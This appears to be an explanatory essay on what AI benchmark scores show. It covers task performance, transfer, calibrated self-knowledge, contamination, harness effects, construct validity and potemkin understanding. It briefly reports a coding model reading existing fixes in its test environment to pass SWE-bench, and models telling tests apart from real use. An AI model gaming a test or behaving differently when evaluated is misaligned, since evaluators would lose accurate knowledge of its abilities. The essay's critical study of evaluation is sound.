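# Task performance, structural understanding and self-awareness in AI evaluation

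## Three different claims that a test score can be used to support

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do and how far people can rely on them. Much of it uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, photographs to label, or questions from a medical licensing exam. Many of the systems now tested this way are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer in text.

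A high benchmark score shows that a system answered certain questions correctly. It does not establish that the system understands the structure behind the answers and can therefore handle new cases, or that it knows where its competence ends. People often infer both from the score, but two systems with the same score can differ in both respects.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarks to DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, which had funded ambitious projects in translation and object recognition but could not tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s, it adopted a common procedure: everyone worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and DARPA measured the results on data the builders had not seen. A benchmark of this type has four parts: a problem that says what to predict, a dataset with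 one portion for training and another for evaluation, a metric, and a public ranking. Benchmarks for language models usually aim to measure something more abstract. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 of them and describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon", such as reasoning.

### How a benchmark produces a score

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. Its phenomenon, in the terms of Bean and colleagues, is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to write a short answer to each problem, and its metric is exact match. A problem might ask how much change a customer gets from 20 dollars after buying three notebooks at 4 dollars each. A system gets the point if it answers 8 but not if it answers 12, whatever working led to the number. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of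 the benchmarks they reviewed, and it was the only metric in 40.7%.

With a mark *s* of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, the score on *n* questions is an average:

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the same quantity as an average error over the evaluation data. Under exact matching, the score is one minus that error.

The evaluator also makes a number of choices before marking any answers. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sampled 1,000 questions from each benchmark that had more than that and gave the models no worked examples. Where the scoring program needed an exact label, they added instructions such as "Respond only with a number". Other choices could have given other scores, so a score describes a system under stated conditions. Most important for the argument,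 the formula has no term for how the system arrived at an answer or how sure it was.

### The three claims and what each predicts

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates a measurement from the claims people base on it. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, that score is a measurement. Someone might then claim that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The textbook claim is a fairly small step from the score, because the two kinds of problem share techniques. The claim about expert reasoning is a much larger step, because human reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), and olympiad accuracy is weak evidence of these. Freiesleben and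 Zezulka write the general point as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement *M* yields an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*. The three claims in this section differ in the assumptions they need, and so in the further behaviour that would support them.

The most modest claim is that the system performs the task. Task performance is how often a system produces the required output on a given set of tasks under given conditions. The claim implies that the system will succeed at about the same rate on new questions of the same kind from the same source. Three assumptions are enough to support it: the test questions played no part in building the system, they are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. On 100 questions, a system whose true success rate is 80% will usually score between 72 and 88 by chance alone. Yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks that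 Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The prediction can fail even when nobody has deliberately changed the task. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that systems must sort into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt it in 2019 using the original collection method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, although their ranking stayed the same. Recht's group attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of photographs were collected.

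A stronger claim is that the system understands the structure behind the task. Structural understanding is a grasp of the relations that generate the correct answers in a domain, shown by using them correctly in new cases. (Philosophers disagree about whether understanding takes more than this.) In the notebook problem, the relation is that the change equals the payment minus price times quantity. Someone who has grasped it can work out the cost of fuel for a delivery van as easily as the cost of notebooks, and can also work out the number of notebooks from the change. The claim therefore predicts transfer, which is success on tasks that share the structure of familiar ones but differ in surface, setting or question. A score on familiar questions cannot confirm that prediction, because the system may have met very similar problems in training. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics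 Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues that accuracy cannot even in principle distinguish an understanding of physics from prior exposure to similar problems, and that a bigger benchmark does not help. This seems right for familiar questions, but less clearly so for questions altered so that the remembered answer no longer fits, because accuracy on those does carry some information about what the system has learned.

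The third claim is that the system has competence self-knowledge, meaning that it knows which tasks it can and cannot do. Such a system should report more confidence on questions it gets right, express doubt or ask for help on those it gets wrong, and be less confident overall on material it handles badly. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests this quite directly by asking a model expert-level questions and then, in a separate turn of the conversation, asking for a yes or no on whether it was able to answer correctly. A system can be bad at a task and still know its limits very well, for example if it gets nine questions in ten wrong but can identify which nine.

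### Four systems with one score

A hypothetical example shows how the three claims differ. Four systems, A, B, C and D, take a test of 100 familiar questions, and each gets 80 right. They then take 100 more questions that have the same structure but different names, quantities and settings. The new questions are no harder for anyone who understands that structure. For every question in both sets, each system also states how likely its answer is to be right.

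| System | Familiar questions: right | Familiar questions: stated confidence | Altered questions: right | Altered questions: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 80% on all 100 | 44 of 100 | 80% on all 100 |
| B | 80 of 100 | 80% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% on all 100 |
| C | 80 of 100 | 95% on 80 (76 right); 20% on 20 (4 right) | 44 of 100 | 95% on 40 (38 right); 10% on 60 (6 right) |
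| D | 80 of 100 | 95% on 80 (76 right); 20% on 20 (4 right) | 80 of 100 | 95% on 80 (76 right); 20% on 20 (4 right) |

The headline score, shown in the column for familiar questions answered correctly, is 80 for all four systems. A finer analysis of the same marks may not distinguish the systems. If all four got the same 80 questions right, their marks would be identical question by question, and so would anything computed from them, including a margin of error or a breakdown by topic. If the systems kept answering at the same rate, asking 10,000 familiar questions instead of 100 would only establish the 80% figure more precisely for each of them.

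On the altered questions, B and D still get 80 right, as we would expect if they had structural understanding, while A and C fall to 44, a drop much too large to be due to chance. Much of what A and C learned from familiar material was tied to that material. These results are evidence about understanding but don't prove it, since D might still fail under some other alteration.

Stated confidence divides the group differently. A and B give every answer the same 80%, which doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. On the familiar set, 16 of C and D's 20 errors are among the questions they marked as doubtful. C gets most of the altered questions wrong, but it lowers its confidence to 10% on 60 of them, and 54 of those answers are wrong. A scores the same as C on both sets but still states 80% confidence on the altered set, where it gets 44 of 100 questions right. B's 80% matches its success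 rate on both sets but doesn't help anyone find its errors. Standard measures of confidence quantify this difference between matching the overall success rate and identifying which answers are wrong.

Both additions are necessary, because altered questions alone would not distinguish A from C or B from D, and confidence on the familiar set alone would not distinguish A from B or C from D.

Real models with similar scores also differ, though less neatly. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) ranks a large population of models by accuracy on three benchmarks and by scores for other behavioural traits. Models with neighbouring accuracy ranks can have clearly different trait scores, and one model, Galactic-Qwen-14B-Exp2, ranks 419 places lower for robustness than for accuracy. These traits do not correspond exactly to the three properties defined above, so the result supports only the general point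 that models can differ in ways accuracy does not measure.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A construct is a property that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning, structural understanding or competence self-knowledge. The idea comes from psychological testing, particularly a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. In a passage that Salaudeen and colleagues quote, they wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, a benchmark's validity depends on the claim its scores are used to support. The score of 80 out of 100 in the table may be good evidence that a system performs the familiar task but poor evidence that it understands anything. The evidence for validity usually includes a definition of the construct, an argument that the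 tasks require it and little else, and a pattern of results in which scores agree with those of other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and agree less with those of tests of different constructs (discriminant validity).

Existing benchmarks often do poorly by this standard. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of articles offered any evidence for their benchmark's construct validity. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did. BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. These correlations need careful interpretation, because distinct abilities may improve together from one generation of models to the next, but they do show that a benchmark's name is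 weak evidence of what it measures.

An average over mixed questions can also be a poor guide to performance on one type of question. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 models to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. The total score followed accuracy outside science and mathematics more closely than accuracy within them. Someone who chose the top 50 models by total score for reasoning-heavy work would miss about 22% of the models they would have chosen by science and mathematics score.

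These tests do not show whether a system has conscious experience. Comparing a stated confidence of 95% with the system's actual success rate gives the same result whether or not the system experiences anything. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) similarly treats awareness in artificial systems as a set of abilities to process, store and use information for goal-directed action, without making any claim about consciousness.

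The differences between A, B, C and D matter in practice to someone who relies on a system for work unlike the test. If that person accepts every answer given with at least 80% confidence and checks the rest, then on the altered questions they will accept 56 wrong answers from A, 20 from B, 2 from C and 4 from D. Work unlike the test is common enough, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they succeed on some difficult tasks but fail on simpler ones, so the difficulty of a test is a poor guide to what else a system can do.

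## What a correct answer shows about task performance

Even the modest claim that a system performs a task covers only further questions from the same source, asked under the same conditions. Extending it to other sources or conditions requires a separate argument.

### What a score on held-out questions supports

Suppose a source can supply any number of questions, and under fixed conditions a system answers a proportion *p* of them correctly. Nobody can ask them all, so evaluators ask *n* and use the share of right answers as an estimate of *p*. If the questions are independent random draws, the typical error of the estimate is

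standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and about 95% of scores will fall within two standard errors of *p*. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. For a system with a true success rate of 77%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so any score from 71% to 83% would be unremarkable.

The estimate works only if the questions are held out, meaning they were not used to build the system. A program that stored every training question with its answer would get all of those right but might get every new question wrong. Held-out questions avoid this problem because the builders finish the system before testing it on them, so it cannot have adapted to the quirks of that sample.

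This protection weakens as the held-out questions are reused. Suppose a team tests twenty versions of a system on the same 100 held-out questions, and each version has a true success rate of 80%. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 87% by luck. Publishing that score would overstate that version's true success rate by about seven points, even though nobody trained anything on a test question. Bean and colleagues describe a similar process across a whole field, in which researchers trying to improve on a popular benchmark develop techniques that suit it in particular, and over time this amounts to contaminating it.

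Even a fresh test supports conclusions only about the source of its questions. AIME, an American school mathematics contest, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers. The formula also assumes random sampling, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in their review used it for any of their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that happened to be available.

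For a test result to carry over to real use, the conditions also have to stay the same, and it is hard to control whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so their behaviour in a test may not carry over.

### How a system can be right without the ability

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a system's training data. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. The system receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before programmers fixed it. It then writes a change, which succeeds only if it passes tests the system cannot see.

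OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit behind that advice. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much specific detail they produced. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a task's identification number alone.

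GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which later release of the software had introduced the parameter. A correct answer like this is evidence that the model remembers the software's history, but only weak evidence that it can repair unfamiliar code. OpenAI also found that models succeeded more often on problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added to any score, so the audit is stronger evidence that models had seen the problems than of how much this inflated their scores.

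A system can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a model that beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. Its test environment contained each project's complete version history, including later changes, and the model read the existing fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research organisation prevents this in its own runs by deleting the later history and blocking network access.

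Sometimes a surface cue gives away the answer. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. People had been unknowingly making slight movements as the taps reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop when he saw them. His correct answers showed that he could detect these movements, not that he could do arithmetic.

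In machine learning, shortcut learning is a system's reliance on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but has no essential connection with it. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues documented an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection would not expose the problem, because they carry the tag too. Unlike contamination, which makes a score a bad estimate of *p*, a shortcut can leave the estimate accurate and still mislead anyone who wants to know what the system has learned.

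Finally, the scoring may accept wrong answers. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and evaluators mark each program by running a few tests on it. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded those tests about eightyfold and found that a substantial amount of the code that had passed was wrong. The extra tests also changed how some models ranked.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence from performance in such cases. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. Someone too tired or distracted to follow a long sentence still knows the grammar. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a machine's failure may reflect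 constraints on its performance, and that a fair comparison must account for the different constraints on people and machines.

Clever Hans and the tagged photographs are cases of success without the competence it suggests. The SWE-bench audit also contains many cases where failure doesn't show a lack of competence. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 59.4% of the problems, the tests or the description had faults serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible. Some tests required unspecified details. One imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

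The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited problems, so about 82 were faulty, or 16% of the full set of 500. A system working only from the descriptions would therefore have trouble scoring much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. Near that ceiling, having seen the answers is one of the easier ways to gain more points.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it turned out to have similar faults. OpenAI later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and reported that human reviewers had identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. Leading models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

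Wording, output format and length limits can also hide competence. According to Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks require structured output such as JSON, which can itself be difficult for a model. They recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries. They also cite experiments with repeated trials in which a model produced its best answers only rarely, so a single attempt would usually not have shown that it could do the tasks.

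This distinction can be used to explain away any result, since a model's defenders can blame every failure on performance and its critics can attribute every success to a shortcut. To avoid this, each side has to name the supposed obstacle or cue, remove it and test again. For example, if a model stops failing once it has enough room to write its answer, the length limit was to blame. If it keeps failing, that explanation is much weaker. The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study of models' failures on long puzzles, is partly about whether length limits caused those failures.

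### How far the set-up moves a score

When a model works on a task over many steps, a test also measures the code around the model, which constructs its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of its progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness and defines the whole system as a language model plus a harness. (Many researchers say "scaffold" instead.) A score for GPT-5 on SWE-bench is thus a score for GPT-5 in a particular harness.

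Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks independently, has analysed how choices at each stage of testing affect the result. Two controlled comparisons isolate the effect of the harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three harnesses with five models on questions for general-purpose assistants. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested three harnesses with two models on 50 command-line tasks.

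| What changed | Model | Benchmark | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature (randomness of output) | gpt-oss | GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80% | Epoch AI |
| Harness | GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points | Epoch AI |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points | Epoch AI |
| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA | up to 28 points | Starace |
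| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, MiniMax M2.5 | Terminal-Bench Pro | 0 to 8 points | Vats and Golev |
| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6 | GPQA Diamond | about 80% to under 40% | Epoch AI's chart, as The Decoder reads it |

The first row is compatible with no effect. GPQA Diamond is small enough for chance to produce a spread of six points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test without changing anything.

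The gap in the last row arose because some hosting companies returned errors, empty replies or answers that stopped too early, and Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. The gap is not evidence that GLM-4.6 knows less science when one company hosts it than when another does. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing a score, but a careless evaluation could leave them in.

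Epoch AI found that the choice of harness had larger effects on weaker models, but Starace's 28-point effect came from a recent, capable model. Vats and Golev found modest differences in pass rates but up to a fortyfold difference in the amount of text processed per solved task. These studies used different harnesses and tasks, so readers have no standard correction to apply to a published score.

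Improving the evaluation set-up can raise scores without any change in the models. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and length limits for SWE-bench Verified and re-evaluated key models, and their scores rose significantly. At least some of the failures that had looked like inability were due to the earlier set-up.

On a simple test, however, different evaluators can agree quite well. Epoch AI found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores matched independent runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two scores were 86.4% and 84.8%.

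### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Most of these problems concern individual tests, but the broadest evidence on general practice comes from Bean and colleagues, whose 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from major research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the benchmark articles (78.2%) defined what was being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 35.2% of the articles compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities. Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area.

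These percentages depend on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without formal peer review. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a separate review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre identified nine systemic problems, including poor construct validity and incentives that encourage gaming.

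*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from evidence of this kind that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". The charge of overselling seems fair, but "largely useless" goes too far, because an article that reports no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test. Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores on it. They object mainly to interpreting those scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

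Desai and colleagues studied the question using results instead of documentation. They analysed 48 of their benchmarks, after excluding four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems. When they compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer and scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

One example from BBQ, the test of social bias, suggests why its scores correlate so closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks. Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct response is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly, so a high score partly measures reasoning.

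### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Even so, benchmarks have been useful, and critics need to explain why. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In defending them, he gives more weight to rankings than to absolute scores. A researcher choosing between two methods needs to know which is better, and a fault that shifts every score by a similar amount doesn't change their order.

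Image recognition provides good evidence for this view. The ranking of models was stable on the rebuilt ImageNet. In 2024, Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt also trained the past decade's main model designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in content. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

The argument applies less clearly to today's language models. Every design in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same data, whereas companies train language models on different and mostly undisclosed data. If one model was trained on many of the test questions and another on few, contamination can change their ranking as well as their scores. Rankings in AI research can also change for other reasons. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers often revise their conclusions about which methods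 are best when experimental settings change.

Direct evidence on language models is mixed. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of three models with those from HELM, an earlier large-scale evaluation. The average rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on the four with formatting problems. Both numbers are weak evidence because the comparison covered so few models.

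Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its overall capabilities index. The figure is high partly because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. General progress between generations of models raises it further.

A ranking is therefore fairly trustworthy when the gaps are large and the systems took the test under the same conditions. Small gaps at the top deserve less trust. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that computing infrastructure alone could change coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. Many users also need to know whether a system is accurate enough to use, which even a correct ranking doesn't show. A company that can tolerate one error in a hundred invoices, for example, can use a ranking to choose which system to try first, but not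 to check that the system stays within that limit.

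## Whether passing a human exam shows that a model grasps a concept

Many benchmarks for language models take their questions from exams written for people, such as medical licensing exams. When a person passes one, we usually conclude that they understand the subject, even though they answered only a small fraction of the possible questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) examined what justifies that conclusion for people and whether it also holds for models. They accept that a model's score predicts how well it will answer further questions from the same source, but they doubt that it shows the model can do the other things that someone who understands the concepts could do.

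### The argument from human misunderstandings

The argument has six steps:

1. Nobody can check every use of a concept, so an exam has to sample a few.
2. People misunderstand a concept in only a small number of ways, and each way produces a regular pattern of errors.
3. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions that nobody with any of those misunderstandings would get entirely right.
4. So a person who answers all of these questions correctly understands the concept.
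5. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does and still answer the exam questions correctly.
6. So the exam is a valid test of a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings match the human ones.

A haiku, for example, is a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will define the haiku wrongly, write haikus with an extra syllable in the middle line and reject correct ones. These errors all come from the same mistaken belief, so one well-chosen question is enough to reveal it.

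The formal version starts with a set *X* of all the texts relevant to a concept, including definitions as well as examples. An interpretation is a function

*f*: *X* → {0, 1}

with the value 1 for texts that are valid under that interpretation and 0 for the rest. The correct interpretation is *f*∗. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can hold, and *F*ₗ is the corresponding set for language models. A keystone is a set of questions *S*, with none to spare, such that for every *f* in *F*ₕ:

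if *f*(*x*) = *f*∗(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*∗

Among people, only someone who understands the concept answers every keystone question correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it also answers them all correctly but its *f* differs from *f*∗ on some other question. Each question where the two differ is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

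In the following invented example, people can misunderstand the haiku in only two ways. A 1 means the person or model accepts the text as valid.

| Interpretation | Definition: "5-7-5 syllables" | Poem with 5-7-5 | Poem with 5-8-5 | Poem with 4-7-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (*f*∗) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who accepts any three-line poem | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
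| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The definition is a keystone by itself because both mistaken people reject it. The model accepts the definition but also accepts the 5-8-5 poem, which makes the poem a potemkin. The poem would work equally well as a keystone for people, since both mistaken people get it wrong, but the model would fail that test. Two tests can therefore be interchangeable for people and give opposite results for a model.

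Mancoridis and colleagues report that GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then failed to produce a rhyme when asked to write in it. When they asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they did not.

Step 6 is stronger than the formal result. The paper shows that a keystone is valid for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, but it can also be valid when the two sets differ, as long as no wrong interpretation in *F*ₗ agrees with *f*∗ on the whole keystone. For instance, a model's interpretation of haiku might require every haiku to mention a frog. Perhaps no person interprets haiku this way, but asking the model for a definition would reveal the error. So the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that an exam's validity for people doesn't guarantee its validity for models. This still undermines the usual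 inference from passing an exam to understanding the concept, and a single potemkin shows that a given keystone fails for a given model.

### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how common potemkins are, the researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) to define each concept. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2%.

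A correct definition served as the keystone, and the models then had to use the concept in three ways:

- **Classifying:** the model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The literary examples included lines from poetry competitions held after the models' training had ended, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples.
- **Generating:** the model produced an instance that met extra conditions. A literary prompt could ask for an example about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
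- **Editing:** the model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. It might have to complete a haiku with a part missing.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. Across the seven models, it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

These figures are not on the same scale. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying to make guessing equal 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The other two rates are not doubled, so 0.40 means that 40% of the responses were wrong. Classifying looks like the hardest task in the published results, although it had the lowest error rate before doubling.

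An error rate of 27.5% is still high for systems that had just defined the concepts correctly, but some of the errors may not be due to misunderstanding. One game theory task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number was different and a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal (meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse). Someone who understands Pareto optimality could still make a mistake constructing that table. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task, but each had at most nine to do.

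Classification is a cleaner test, and its results varied a lot by subject. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.18 in game theory (9% of answers wrong) and 0.82 for psychological biases (41% wrong). The bias examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct label was the majority view of three psychologists. Some of the models' errors on these posts may be reasonable disagreements about borderline cases.

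### Testing a model against its own answers

High potemkin rates could mean that a model has a slightly wrong but consistent idea of a concept, or that it has no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models (the original seven plus o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. Each model then judged, in a separate query, whether each of its own examples was an instance.

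The researchers doubled the share of mismatches to get an incoherence score. They give the range as 0.02 to 0.64, although the lowest overall score in their table is 0.03, for o3-mini. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.64, so it contradicted itself on about 32% of its own examples. The average score was 0.22, which means mismatches on 11% of examples. This test needs no human marking, but it cannot detect a consistent mistake. For example, a model that always treated 5-8-5 as the syllable pattern of a haiku could write one in that pattern, judge it correct and get a perfect score.

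Another procedure extends the idea to any subject with a benchmark. The model first answers a conceptual question from a benchmark, in this case MMLU. If it answers correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error added. The same model then grades the answers in new queries. Rejecting an answer meant to be right, or accepting one meant to be wrong, counts as a potemkin. The average rate was 0.62. This figure is also doubled, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

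The researchers call this rate a lower bound on the true rate of potemkins. If the model rejects its own answer, it must have misunderstood something, either when it answered (if the answer was wrong) or when it graded (if the answer was right), and both cases count. It has also misunderstood something when it accepts its own wrong answer, but the procedure doesn't count this case.

The weak point is the assumption that every wrong answer or grade shows a misunderstanding, which the paper's own example calls into question. A model correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a new question asking how two people are related if a grandfather of one's father and a grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It answered "third cousins", which is right because their great-grandfathers were brothers. The model then marked this answer wrong when grading it. That could show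 confusion about what a third cousin is, but someone who knows the definition can also make this mistake by losing count of the generations.

Slips of this kind can add up to a high rate. Suppose a model understands every concept but answers wrongly by accident with probability *a* and grades wrongly by accident with probability *g*. If the slips are independent, it will reject the following share of the answers that it meant to be right:

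*a*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *a*)*g*

With *a* = 10% and *g* = 15%, this is 22%. On the answers with a deliberate error, only grading slips matter, so the share is 15%. With equal numbers of both kinds, the average is 18.5%, and the published rate would be 0.37 for a model that misunderstood nothing. Grading each answer several times would help show whether real models slip this often, because accidental errors should vary between gradings, while a misunderstanding should usually persist.

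The rate can also rise because a model writes an ambiguous question, or because it fails to introduce the error it was supposed to add, so that accepting the altered answer is correct. Each model also writes its own questions, so one that writes harder questions may look worse. This may partly explain why the two self-tests disagree about which models do well. Gemini 2.0 had a low incoherence score of 0.09 but the highest rate in the automated procedure, 0.86, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 on incoherence and 0.36 in the automated procedure.

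The 31% is best read as a measure of how often a model's answers and grades are inconsistent with each other. It is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every slip counts as misunderstanding. Under the formal definition every slip does count, because *f* is a fixed function and any wrong value makes it differ from *f*∗. But by that standard, a person who miscounts the syllables of a single poem doesn't understand haikus. That person's slip is one of performance, not competence, and some of the models' slips may be too.

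### Are people really different?

Mancoridis and colleagues describe GPT-4o's answers about ABAB rhymes as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", which is a very strong claim about people. Students memorise definitions they can't use, and teachers add applied questions to exams because of it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) also cites clinical research on people who correctly identify what others believe but fail to use this when predicting what they will do.

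A defender of the framework can reply that if people can recite a definition without understanding it, the definition was never a keystone. This reply is correct and leaves the formal argument intact, but it undermines the experiment, which used definitions as its keystones. If a definition doesn't show understanding even in people, a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it has not shown a distinctly nonhuman kind of failure.

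The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They agree that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until the student had applied it a few times. So they simulated larger keystones, made up of the definition plus several correct classifications, and checked how often a model that passed then answered ten more classification questions correctly. Larger keystones improved the results only modestly. This reply is useful, but the requirement is strict, because a system that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

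Definitions may be especially weak evidence of understanding in language models, which have read many of them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) concludes that models know the field's terms well and notice when someone uses one in the wrong context. But when a definition sounds right for its context, they can't reliably judge whether it is correct, and they sometimes reject correct ones. Asking a model to pick the one accurate definition from several plausible versions might therefore make a better keystone than asking it to write one.

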